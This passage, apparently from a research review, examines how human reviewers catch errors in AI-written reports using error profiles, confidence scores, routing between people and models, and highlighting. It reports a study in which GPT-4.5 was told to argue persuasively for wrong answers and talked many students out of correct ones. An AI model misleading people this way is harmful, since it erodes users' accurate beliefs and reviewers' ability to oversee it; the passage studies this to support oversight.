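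The two rankings selected different wrong answers for review. Ranking by risk alone left 88.1% of all wrong answers uncorrected, while ranking by review value left 71.6%, which raised the number of corrected errors from about 43 to about 102. The table shows where the 144 reviews went in one run.

| Planted error | Ease of correction | Severity | Reviewed | Fixable under the test's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
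| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 56 of 60 | 60 |
| Reversed direction, such as "rose" for "fell" | 0.81 | 1 | 30 of 60 | 60 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 13 of 60 | 32 |
| Conclusion that doesn't match the evidence | 0.20 | 3 | 45 of 120 | 0 |
| Scope distortion | 0.09 | 2 | 0 of 60 | 0 |

Ranking by review value sent nearly all the wrong numbers to review, but none of the 60 scope distortions, which are overstatements such as presenting a result from one region as true of a whole country. Park and colleagues rate a scope distortion as twice as severe as a wrong number, but its very low score for ease of correction outweighs this. Ranking by review value therefore corrected more errors than ranking by risk but left more of the serious ones. When Park and colleagues weighted each remaining error by its severity, it left 0.668 of the total, compared with 0.549 for ranking by risk.

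The weights are assumptions, and the result depends on them. Park and colleagues calculate ease of correction from two scores for each type of error. When they raised all of these scores by 0.2, the advantage of ranking by review value disappeared (0.888 uncorrected, compared with 0.881 for risk alone). When they instead shifted the scores randomly by up to 0.3 in either direction, ranking by review value still corrected more errors in 84% of trials.

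The test also favours the formula to some extent. The ranking and the rules for what counts as fixable both depend on the type of error, so a method that puts easily fixed types first is bound to do well. Half of the answers in the test were wrong, far more than in most real work. When Park and colleagues reduced the share of wrong answers to 5%, as in the battery report, the advantage halved, with 0.551 of the errors left uncorrected instead of 0.632.

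The test also involved no human reviewers. It gives credit only for a correction that follows directly from the evidence, not for deleting a sentence or sending it to a specialist. A reviewer who notices that the battery report presents a regional survey as a national trend can cut the sentence in seconds, so overstatements may be among the easiest errors for her to deal with. She would do better to base her weights on her own past reviews, counting how many errors of each kind she recognised and how long they took to deal with.

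## Is a profile a better guide than the model's own confidence?

An error profile gives all 30 recent figures in the battery report the same rating, so it can't help a reviewer with time for only 20 decide which to check. Confidence scores can help the reviewer rank the figures, and can also flag a doubtful statement that the profile misses. But a wrong answer can also score high. For example, a model that learned an old sales figure in training may repeat it with full confidence every time.

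### Where do confidence scores come from?

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot, but the reply is also generated text and may have little to do with how often the model is right.

Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. If 45 out of 50 answers are the same, the confidence score is 90%. This takes many times as much computing as asking once, and with longer answers a program has to decide which ones mean the same thing.

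A probe is a small program that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it writes, and estimates from them how likely the output is to be right. It is fast once trained, but it needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most frontier models.

*SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on single claims within longer answers, which is how someone reviewing a report has to check it. The answers came from Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and human annotators judged 18.6% of 2,000 claims to be wrong. The table shows what fraction of the errors were in the fifth of claims with the lowest confidence, calculated from the paper's error rates for the other four fifths.

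| Source of the score | Errors in the least confident fifth |
|---|---|
| Probe (SpanUQ) | 55% |
| Repeated sampling (10 answers) | 31% |
| Stated confidence | 29% |
| Random choice | 20% |

Among the fifth of claims with the lowest probe confidence, about half were wrong. Repeated sampling and stated confidence were at a disadvantage here because they gave each answer a single score, so they couldn't rank the claims within it.

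### Calibration and telling right from wrong

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that about 80% of the statements with a score of 80% are right. A calibrated score can still be useless for deciding what to check. For example, the battery report is 95% accurate, so a score of 95% for every statement would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the statements from one another.

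To guide checking, a model's confidence scores need to be higher for right outputs than for wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 1 if the scores separate right from wrong outputs perfectly and 0.5 if they do no better than chance.

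A profile has an AUROC too, since it sorts outputs into more and less trusted groups. For a profile with one slice,

AUROC = ½ × (1 + error share − fraction of right outputs that are in the slice)

In the battery report, the slice of recent figures contains 60% of the errors and 24 of the 190 correct statements (13%), so its AUROC is ½ × (1 + 0.60 − 0.13), or 0.74. Profiles built from Stringham and colleagues' school maths results would do worse. If the weak curriculum standards are of average size, the AUROC is about 0.65 for GPT-3.5-turbo, which has five of them, and 0.55 for GPT-4o, which has one.

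AUROC measures the ranking of the whole list, though, and a reviewer who can make only 20 checks cares only about the top of it. Flagging the one standard where GPT-4o is weak gives a low AUROC because most of the errors are on other standards, but that standard would still be a good place to start checking.

### Does it help to give people the low-confidence items?

Confidence worked well in a fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users 50 times. Its most common judgment was its verdict, and the fraction of runs that agreed was its confidence. People took over wherever confidence was low, a method called selective prediction.

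The AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of human raters judged 80.6% correctly. When the raters' vote replaced the AI's verdict on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, accuracy rose to 89.3%. On those sentences the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts. When raters could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict, accuracy reached 91.3%.

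The 280 sentences with "low-confidence verdicts" were 15% of the total and contained about 47% of the AI's errors, roughly three times as many as a random 15% would contain. GPT-3.5-turbo's errors were concentrated to a similar degree in the maths standards where it was weak. Nobody reviewed the 125 or so errors in the remaining sentences, because the AI's confidence in those verdicts was higher. The gain may be slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold from among those that gave the highest accuracy on the same sentences.

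Rishub Jain also led two follow-up studies of the approach on other kinds of task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9% of the 952 test questions correctly. The best way of routing questions by confidence raised this to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers. The study was far too small to show that such a difference was real.

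The raters could add little, because they scored 49.9% on their own and were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The model's confidence also did not identify those questions. On the ones about deception, its AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, therefore looked for tasks on which both people and models often fail. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The raters judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or whether a statement about a culture was true. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But on 12.7% of the items the raters' answer was right and Sonnet's was wrong, so a perfect router, which would pick the right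 answer whenever either the raters or Sonnet had it, would have scored 78.0%.

No real router came close. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, calibration method and rater-model pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source, whether raters or model. Across all test items combined, routing between Sonnet and unassisted raters did raise accuracy slightly, from 67.0% to 68.0%.

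Stated confidence did carry some information, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash, higher than those of the maths profiles. But, as in learning to defer, good routing also depends on whether a person is more likely to be right than the model, and that varied between tasks. Among questions about cultures where at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, the raters alone were right on 33 and Sonnet alone on 17. On a set of reasoning problems, the corresponding counts were 11 and 17, in Sonnet's favour.

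High confidence also left errors in place that people could have corrected. On 39 unsafe household tasks, the raters were right and Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, but the routing rule kept Sonnet's answer. Another rule, fitted to Gemini's scores, chose Gemini's answer for every item and so missed all 418 that only the raters got right.

In another condition, Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order. These raters were right on 20.6% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. This difference doesn't establish the effect of the help, because the conditions ran as separate studies with no record of random assignment. But if seeing the model's suggestions makes people repeat its errors, a reviewer who has already read the report will correct fewer of the low-confidence errors than an unassisted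 rater would.

### Can known patterns do the routing instead?

In an appendix, Shi and colleagues tested something close to an error profile. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people did better than models on facts that a single web search can settle, and at recognising manipulation and everyday fraud. Models did better on questions that take several steps, and at detecting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into written rules, which the model GPT-5.4-mini used to decide whether a person or an AI should answer each question.

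The default was the AI, with five exceptions:

- facts about named people, places or works that anyone can look up
- social manipulation
- familiar signs of fraud
- tasks that need a slow, careful procedure, such as counting letters
- judgments that depend on shared culture

GPT-5.4-mini also supplied the AI's answers. Routing by the rules scored 1.1 points lower than using those answers alone, or 1.2 points lower when the instructions included eight worked examples. With only eight datasets, neither difference was statistically significant. Both versions scored about 15 points below a perfect router. The rules clearly beat the AI on one dataset of deceptive messages, by roughly five points, but giving every question in that dataset to people would have scored another six or seven points higher.

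There are several likely reasons why this profile did no better than confidence. Its patterns came from an older model and a different mix of questions, and Shi and colleagues suspect that such patterns are specific to a domain. One slice was too broad, so the rules sent 98% of the questions in a set of factual queries to people. Other slices were hard to recognise. Of 54 logic puzzles, 20 switched between person and AI when the worked examples were added, because the router classed the same puzzle as careful procedure in one version and as formal reasoning in the other. The rules were also based on people being able to search the web, and nobody knows whether the raters did.

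The test was also harder than a reviewer's job. The router had to choose between two answers without seeing either, whereas a reviewer reads the model's statement and can look for a source.

The main confidence experiments used other models, so the appendix doesn't fairly compare the two guides. A separate analysis compared them on Sonnet's answers. The rules captured 191 corrections by raters that routing by repeated sampling missed, and repeated sampling captured 26 that the rules missed. But the rules also replaced more of Sonnet's right answers with wrong ones. On the unsafe household tasks, one method captured five corrections and the other eight, with none in common.

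A pattern taken from the task itself looks much more promising. The questions about cultures asked whether each of four possible answers was true, and in most cases only one was, but Sonnet sometimes marked several as true. When it did, only the raters were right on 96 questions and only Sonnet was right on 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one answer as true, only the raters were right on 20 questions and only Sonnet was right on 133. Giving people the questions with several answers marked would therefore have added a net 73 correct answers out of 1,227, a gain of six points, while routing by confidence gained at most 1.5 points on this dataset. Shi and colleagues found the pattern in these same results, so it still needs a test on new questions. But Gemini's answers showed it too, and a reviewer can easily see how many answers a model has marked.

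### When a model repeats the same falsehood

Repeated sampling can't detect an error that the model makes every time, which also limits probes trained on repeated samples. To train SpanUQ, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer each question 20 more times and counted how many of those answers contradicted each claim in the original one. If all 20 repeat a falsehood, the probe learns to rate it as certain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training labels made this way can't capture such errors. Among the claims that the extra answers contradicted least, annotators judged 5.8% to be wrong.

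The probe mainly failed by giving too little uncertainty to claims that were time-sensitive or needed historical nuance. A model would probably repeat its errors on such claims, since its training text may contain only the old sales figure. The profile entry "recent figures" covers these errors however confident the model is. Confidence is more useful for errors that vary between attempts, such as a slip in a calculation, and these can occur in slices that no profile lists.

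### Calibrating confidence within each slice

To use both guides, a reviewer can work out separately for each slice what a given confidence score means. She needs statements from past reports that someone has already checked. Suppose that a company has checked ten reports like the one on batteries, and that the model's score is either 85% or 97%. The numbers are invented:

| | Score of 85% | Score of 97% |
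|---|---|---|
| Recent figures | 15 of 60 wrong (25%) | 45 of 240 wrong (19%) |
| Everything else | 30 of 240 wrong (12.5%) | 10 of 1,460 wrong (0.7%) |
| All statements | 45 of 300 wrong (15%) | 55 of 1,700 wrong (3%) |

A recent figure with a score of 97% is wrong 19% of the time, more often than any other kind of statement with a score of 85%, even though the score looks perfectly calibrated in the bottom row. The reviewer should therefore rank statements by the rates in the four upper cells. The next table shows how many wrong statements she would then check, on average, in one new report.

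| Guide | In 20 checks | In 54 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Profile alone | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Both | 4.1 | 9.0 |

With 20 checks, combining the profile with the model's confidence hardly helps, because all the checks go to recent figures anyway. With 54 checks, she can check all 30 recent figures and then the 24 other statements with low confidence scores, which together contain nine of the ten errors.

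When scores take many values, a curve can replace the table. Let u be 1 minus the confidence score. In each slice, one fits two numbers, a and b, to the checked statements:

P(wrong) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × u))

If b is zero in every slice, this is the error profile. If a and b are the same in every slice, it is an ordinary calibrated confidence score. As long as b is positive, the fit changes how statements from different slices rank against each other but keeps their order within each slice, so it can't make a score informative within a slice where it wasn't already.

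There is good evidence that a single calibration curve for all material isn't enough. Shi and colleagues rescaled their scores on all the training data together, which reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the gap within single datasets was still 0.14 to 0.18. A reviewer usually works on one kind of material at a time, so the larger gap is the relevant one for her.

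A score's usefulness can also vary within one kind of task. In Yang's programming tests, the correlation between GPT-4o mini's uncertainty and its errors fell to 0.06 among the answers that took the most effort to check. For LLaMA3-8B, the correlation grew stronger as the effort rose. Unnecessary grouping can do harm, though. Dividing the answers into groups at random led to worse choices of what to check than using a single list.

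A statement can belong to several slices, as the claim about import duties did. Multicalibration methods deal with this by adjusting scores until they are right on average in many overlapping groups at once. Roth and Tolbert place much the same requirement on a set of predictions.

The main obstacle is the amount of checking required. At three minutes a statement, the company's ten reports would take 100 hours. Even then, the company would have only 60 recent figures with low confidence scores, and their true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 37%. That range includes the 19% for recent figures with high scores, so the company can't yet tell whether confidence helps predict errors in recent figures. For now it should treat them all as equally doubtful and use confidence only to rank the other statements, where the difference between 12.5% and 0.7% is far too large to be due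 to chance.

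## Do people who are told a model's weaknesses catch more of its errors?

A profile or a confidence score can direct a reviewer to a wrong statement, but she still has to recognize the error. Knowing the model's weaknesses might help with this too. If she knows the model often gives outdated sales figures, she may check the date on a source she would otherwise have accepted. But the same knowledge might make her accept everything else too readily.

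Experiments on this question have measured three different abilities:

- foreseeing an error: knowing, before seeing the model's answer, that it is likely to be wrong
- recognising an error: seeing that a particular answer is wrong
- correcting an error: replacing the wrong answer with the right one

Predicting where a model will make errors, recognising those errors and correcting them are separate abilities, and a person can have one without the next. The reviewer of the battery report may expect errors in the chemistry but not recognise one when she reads it. She may also recognise that an import duty is out of date but be unable to find the current rate.

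The experiments had people judge every item, so they test whether knowing a model's weaknesses improves people's judgment, not whether it helps them choose what to check.

### Which weaknesses are easiest to learn?

An AI's error boundary is the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal and colleagues, 2019) found that people worked best with systems whose error boundaries were predictable and simple to describe, according to *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). For example, an AI that fails on every sum with more than five digits, and on nothing else, has such a boundary.

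Language models' errors seldom follow such a clear pattern. Even in the battery report, most of the recent figures are right. People start to ignore warnings that appear all the time. Cabrera and colleagues recommend short descriptions, limited to common or serious failures, that help people decide whether to overrule the AI and what to put in place of its answer.

### Descriptions shown next to the answer

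Cabrera and colleagues tested such descriptions on 225 online workers, who each did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. A third of the workers had no AI. Another third saw an AI's answer to each item and read that the AI was 90% accurate. The rest saw the same information and, for some items, a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

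The AI was fake. The researchers decided in advance how many of its answers would be wrong in each group of items:

| | Items per person | Wrong AI answers | Hotel reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 20 | 1 | Any | Any | Any |
| First described group | 5 | 3 | Under 50 words | Clouds and glaciers | Two kinds of wren |
| Second described group | 5 | 4 | More than three exclamation marks | Meadows and golf courses | Two kinds of woodpecker |

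The AI was therefore right on 22 of the 30 items, or 73%, well below the 90% that people had read. The descriptions were an unusually good error profile, because they covered seven of the eight errors, an error share of 87.5%, and the error ratio within the described groups was 2.3. Each description also appeared next to the items it applied to, so people didn't have to work out which items those were.

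Even so, the gains were modest. People with descriptions did significantly better than people without AI on hotel reviews, by about 14 percentage points, and on birds, by about 8. The difference on satellite images was not significant, probably because people already got about 90% right on their own. People with descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall in any of the three tasks than people who had only the AI's answers.

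The descriptions clearly helped people correct errors in only one of the six described groups, the woodpeckers. In that group, people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people with no AI, and the descriptions brought accuracy back up. People could already tell the two woodpeckers apart, so the descriptions mainly stopped the AI from misleading them. From the description that the model often confused these two species, people could also infer that if the AI answered with one, the right answer was probably the other.

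In the hotel task, the descriptions made no significant difference for either of the groups they described. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to overrule it. But the only possible answers were "truthful" and "deceptive", so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a description appeared, and accepted it otherwise, would have got 26 of the 30 items right (87%) without reading any reviews. People with descriptions averaged about 70%, less than the AI alone. They evidently didn't treat the accuracy figure as a reason to reverse the answer, and someone checking a model's output may be just as slow to act on an error rate alone.

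Much of the gain over people without AI came from the 20 items without a description. On these items in the hotel task, accuracy was about 14 points higher for people with plain AI help than for people with no AI, and about 21 points higher for people who also had descriptions. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions made people rely more on the AI for these items, because an AI that makes its errors in known groups seems more dependable outside them. But they report no significant difference on these items between people with descriptions and people with plain AI help in any task, so this effect is uncertain.

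If this effect is real, it may be bad for reviewers. In this experiment, the AI got only one of its 20 answers outside the described groups wrong, so relying on it there was almost always right. Someone who did the same when reading the battery report would accept the four out-of-profile errors. Because each person saw only one such error, the experiment was poorly suited to showing whether the descriptions made people miss it.

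People who saw the descriptions gave the AI similar trust and helpfulness ratings to people who didn't, so asking reviewers how much they trust a model may not reveal a change in how they use it. Some people also noticed weaknesses without the descriptions. One of them said the AI got the main type of bird right but sometimes got the subtype wrong, which states both weaknesses more generally than the descriptions did.

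### Lessons before the work begins

In practice, nobody may have sorted a report's statements into slices, so reviewers have to remember the profile and apply it themselves. Mozannar and colleagues tried to teach people to do this. They turned each group of cases that their algorithm had found and described into a short lesson:

1. The learner does one example from the group, with the AI's answer on view.
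2. The learner finds out whether their own answer and the AI's were right.
3. The learner reads the description of the group, advice to use or ignore the AI there, and how well people and the AI do on such cases. They can also browse more examples.

Learners then repeated the lessons they had got wrong. In an earlier study by the same group, people had to write the descriptions themselves, and only half described the AI's weak areas accurately. That half performed significantly better, though they may simply have been more careful people.

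The lessons were tested on two tasks: deciding whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU with GPT-3.5-turbo. In some conditions, people also saw the advice for each case on screen as they worked. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Traffic lights | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
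| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI and advice on screen | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Person with AI, after lessons, and advice on screen | 79.9 | 73.7 |

In the traffic-light task, the lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 points, and people also worked faster. In the MMLU task, the lessons made no difference. Showing the advice without the lessons seems to have lowered accuracy in that task by about five points and added six seconds per question, although the drop in accuracy wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

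The descriptions may not have caused the gain with traffic lights. Another group had lessons with examples and feedback but no descriptions, and a different algorithm chose the cases for those lessons. This group scored 80.4%. With about 50 people in each group, that is too close to 82.6% to rule out chance. Practice with feedback might explain much of the improvement.

Everyone, including the people without lessons, first read a kind of error profile, a card that stated the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on certain types of case. The experiment therefore measured what lessons add to a card. The card for traffic lights was a poor profile, though, because people couldn't know which of its figures applied to a picture until they had the answer. It said that the AI was right on 62% of pictures with one to four traffic lights and 86% of pictures with none, but the task was to decide whether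 a blurred picture contained any traffic lights.

Several things may explain why the lessons failed on MMLU. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, which sometimes expressed uncertainty, so people already had a warning on those questions. Stringham and colleagues later found that the descriptions were also rather inaccurate. And people on their own answered barely half of the questions correctly, while advice to ignore the AI on a question helps only if the person can answer it without the AI.

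### Can people foresee errors they can't correct?

Stringham and colleagues argue that team accuracy is the wrong way to judge lessons about a model's weaknesses, because someone may know that a model is likely to be wrong and still accept its answer for lack of a better one. They repeated the MMLU study with the same descriptions but asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question, would not use it, or were uncertain.

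They had hoped to use online workers, but in a pilot only two of six gave answers that showed they had understood the task. They instead recruited 20 people from their own circle, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Each person judged 20 questions, took the lessons and then judged the same questions again in a different order. Eighteen of the 20 improved. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a large effect.

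This evidence is weakened by the study's design. The study had no control group, so we don't know how much people would have improved by seeing the questions twice without the lessons. Answers were also scored by whether they followed the lessons, so a person who correctly guessed that the AI would fail on a question could lose the point if the lessons said the AI was good at that kind of question.

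Part of the improvement may also have been automatic. Some questions matched none of the lessons, and the right response was to recognise this. Scores on these questions rose from 0% to 63%, but nobody could have known before the lessons which questions they would not cover. If these questions made up five of each person's 20, as the study's description suggests, they alone added about 16 percentage points to the average score. The total improvement averaged 11 points for people with a graduate background in computer science and 20 points for the others. The lessons clearly taught people something about certain subjects, but the average gain across all the questions that matched a lesson may have been close to zero.

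The results for single subjects show why. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the lessons.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13 | 87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 60 | 92 |
| Sociology | 33 | 67 |
| High school statistics | 50 | 31 |
| Moral scenarios | 64 | 12 |
| Machine learning | 50 | 8 |

Nearly all the subjects on which people's predictions improved were named in the descriptions. The subjects on which predictions got worse were not named, and people seem to have applied descriptions meant for other subjects. People were told in one description that the AI did well on questions related to sociology, and they apparently took this to include moral scenarios. They predicted failure on 16 of the moral questions before the lessons and on only three afterwards.

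A reviewer could make the same mistake with the battery report. If the profile lists the model as reliable on "company information", she may apply this to last quarter's sales, which belong under "recent figures". She could then judge those figures less accurately than if she had never read the profile. Applying a description of a strength too widely is riskier than doing so with a weakness, because it leads to missed errors rather than just unnecessary checks. People recognised 63% of the time that a question fell outside the lessons, but even then they had learned nothing about how far to trust the AI on it.

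### What if people know only that the model is sometimes wrong?

Many organisations give their staff only a general warning that AI makes mistakes, with no error profile. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people in this position in *Confirmation Bias*. They paid 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 difficult two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers knew that the model was right most of the time but not always, and they spent about 20 minutes researching each question online.

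The model was right on 75% of the questions. After about 16 hours of research each, the freelancers were right on 74%, or 73% if GPT-4 also gave them a list of questions to look into. On average, they would have done just as well by accepting every answer from the model.

The freelancers' confidence in the model's answer rose when they first saw it and again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less in those cases, so the research was somewhat informative. But many said they had found nothing to contradict the model and had taken this as a sign that it was right. In fields they didn't know, they could easily have missed the evidence against it. Specialists judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

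An error profile might have shown these freelancers which questions deserved the most time, but it wouldn't have made them better at finding the evidence. A reviewer who looks up a doubtful import duty because the profile lists import rules as a weakness can still stop at the first page that seems to support the report. She may do better to look for a reason the statement is false.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' longer version of the paper (2025) provides some support for this. In another experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5-turbo about similar problems, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Across both groups, people were right 71% of the time, while the model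 alone was right 75% of the time.

A person working with an AI can also score well without recognising any errors. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people using a language model had outscored both the model alone and people alone on MMLU questions. The more messages people exchanged with the model, the less often they reached the right answer. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, which may explain part of this. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. People who do this improve the score on questions they already know, but they catch none of the model's errors on the others.

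### Do people learn a model's weaknesses by using it?

People wouldn't need a written profile if experience taught them when a model is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people at least learn how reliable an assistant is overall. In three of the experiments, students answered 30 questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for a wrong one with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

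One of these experiments randomly assigned 420 students either to learn the right answer after each conversation or not to. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the model was now arguing for a wrong answer. The table shows how many students it persuaded.

| | Right four times before | Wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
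| Students learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

Students who were told the right answers relied much less on an assistant that had misled them. Without this feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference to how much students relied on it, and almost half of them gave up a correct answer because of an assistant that had been wrong every time.

Students without feedback did notice some of the assistant's errors. When it disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they accepted 81% of its true claims but only 48% of its false ones. They often resisted a false claim but trusted the assistant no less the next time. In a similar experiment, also without feedback, students whose assistant was always wrong afterwards reported more errors than students whose assistant was always right. They had still accepted its last answer about as often,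 89% of the time compared with 90%.

A reviewer is usually like the students who got no feedback. She may cut a statement she dislikes without finding out whether it was wrong, and she never hears about most of the errors she accepts. She may therefore read a model's reports for years and learn little about its weaknesses unless somebody tells her the results of checks.

Even regular feedback can lead to misplaced trust. In another of the experiments, students with feedback discussed a final question they had been unsure about. When the assistant argued for a falsehood, it persuaded 96% of them if it had been right four times before, compared with 71% if it had been right only twice. People could come to trust a model in the same way because it does well on most subjects, and then trust it on a subject where it is weak. Jones and colleagues didn't vary the assistant's reliability by subject,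 so their experiments can't show whether feedback would teach people to trust it on logic and doubt it on physics.

The way the assistant presented its answers mattered too. Some of the 420 students had no conversation and saw only a line stating which answer was correct. On the last question, this persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. GPT-4.5 was instructed to be as persuasive as possible, unlike the model that wrote the battery report. But a report also gives reasons for its claims, and the reviewer reads them before deciding whether a claim needs checking.

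## Do marks on suspect passages make reviewers miss errors elsewhere?

A reviewer who knows a model's weaknesses still has to work out which statements they affect. Software can do this for her by marking each passage that may be wrong. In the battery report, it might shade all 30 recent figures, so that she couldn't forget the profile or apply it to the wrong statements. But she might also take a missing mark as a sign that a statement is right, and four of the report's ten errors are in unmarked statements.

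Marks therefore have a benefit and a possible cost. Suppose people miss a fraction m₀ of all errors when there are no marks. With marks, they miss a fraction m₁ of the errors inside the marks and m₂ of those outside. If the marked passages have an error share of s, and errors in both places are equally easy to spot without marks, then marks reduce the total number of missed errors when

s × (m₀ − m₁) > (1 − s) × (m₂ − m₀)

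Marking suspect passages can help reviewers catch more errors in those passages but make them miss more elsewhere. A study that reports only the total number of errors caught can't show whether reviewers missed more in the unmarked text.

### Marks on translations

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) is the most realistic study of marks on AI-written text and involved 42 professional translators. A translation model translated English medical abstracts and social media posts into Italian or Dutch. In the main task, 24 of the translators corrected its translations, with three assigned to each of four conditions in each language. Some saw no marks. Others saw marks from software trained to find translation errors, marks on words where the translation model had been uncertain, or marks on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed.

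With all three kinds of marks, translators were roughly two to four times as likely to change marked text as unmarked text. Much of this difference would have appeared without the marks, because they tended to fall on text that needed work. To isolate the marks' effect, Sarti and colleagues looked at how often translators without marks had changed the same passages. The table gives the percentage of text changed for the marks based on earlier translators' changes. The figures for unmarked text are calculated from the ratios in the study.

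| | Marked passages, marks hidden | Marked passages, marks shown | Other text, marks hidden | Other text, marks shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 18 | 37 | 3 | 8 |
| Dutch | 28 | 26 | 11 | 6 |

The Italian translators who saw marks changed more of both the marked and unmarked text. The Dutch translators who saw them changed about as much of the marked text as colleagues who worked without marks, but only about half as much of the rest. The other two kinds of marks had a similar effect in Dutch, where changes to unmarked text fell from about 12% to 7% or 8%. The Dutch results are what we would expect if marks lead people to neglect unmarked text.

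It isn't proof, though, because some of the edits that the Dutch translators didn't make may have been unnecessary. With only three people in each group, one or two heavy editors could also have a large effect on the results. Sarti and colleagues say that the difference between the languages was consistent across their translators and suggest that culture may play a part.

They also planted 13 serious errors, such as a changed number or an added "not". Translators who saw marks corrected 16–20% more of these than translators who didn't. But most of the planted errors were marked, so the result mainly measures how much marking helps translators correct marked errors and provides little evidence about unmarked ones.

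Most of the translators said afterwards that the marks hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would have missed. But the records of their work suggest otherwise, so reviewers may not be able to tell whether marks are affecting them. After noticing unmarked errors, some translators ignored the marks and checked every sentence.

### Marks on code

Whether marks help also depends on how they are chosen. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short pieces of faulty AI-written code to correct, with up to ten minutes for each. One piece had no marks. Another had marks on tokens the model had given a low probability. The third had marks on tokens that programmers were likely to change, meaning those that at least four of six other programmers had changed.

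| | No marks | Low-probability marks | Predicted-edit marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Marked tokens that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |

The low-probability marks didn't help. A model can be uncertain about a token because there are several good ways to continue, for example when it names a new variable, so many of these marks were on correct code. Programmers were significantly faster with predicted-edit marks than with low-probability marks, but the advantage over no marks was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The predicted-edit marks were also better than those an error profile could provide, because they came from people who had already corrected the same code.

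At first sight, these better marks seem to have drawn attention away from the rest of the code. Programmers who saw them left 87.1% of the unmarked tokens as they were, while programmers without marks left 79.3% of all tokens. But the second figure includes the faulty passages that the marks would have covered. The study's other figures allow a fairer comparison:

1. With predicted-edit marks, programmers kept 35.3% of marked tokens, 87.1% of unmarked ones and 75.3% overall. Marked tokens must therefore have made up about 23% of the code.
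2. Programmers without marks kept 53.5% of those same tokens and 79.3% overall.
3. They must therefore have kept about 87% of the remaining tokens, the same as programmers with marks.

The marks made programmers change more of the marked code without making them change less of the rest. This result is more encouraging than the one for the Dutch translations, although it is also based on counts of edits rather than errors.

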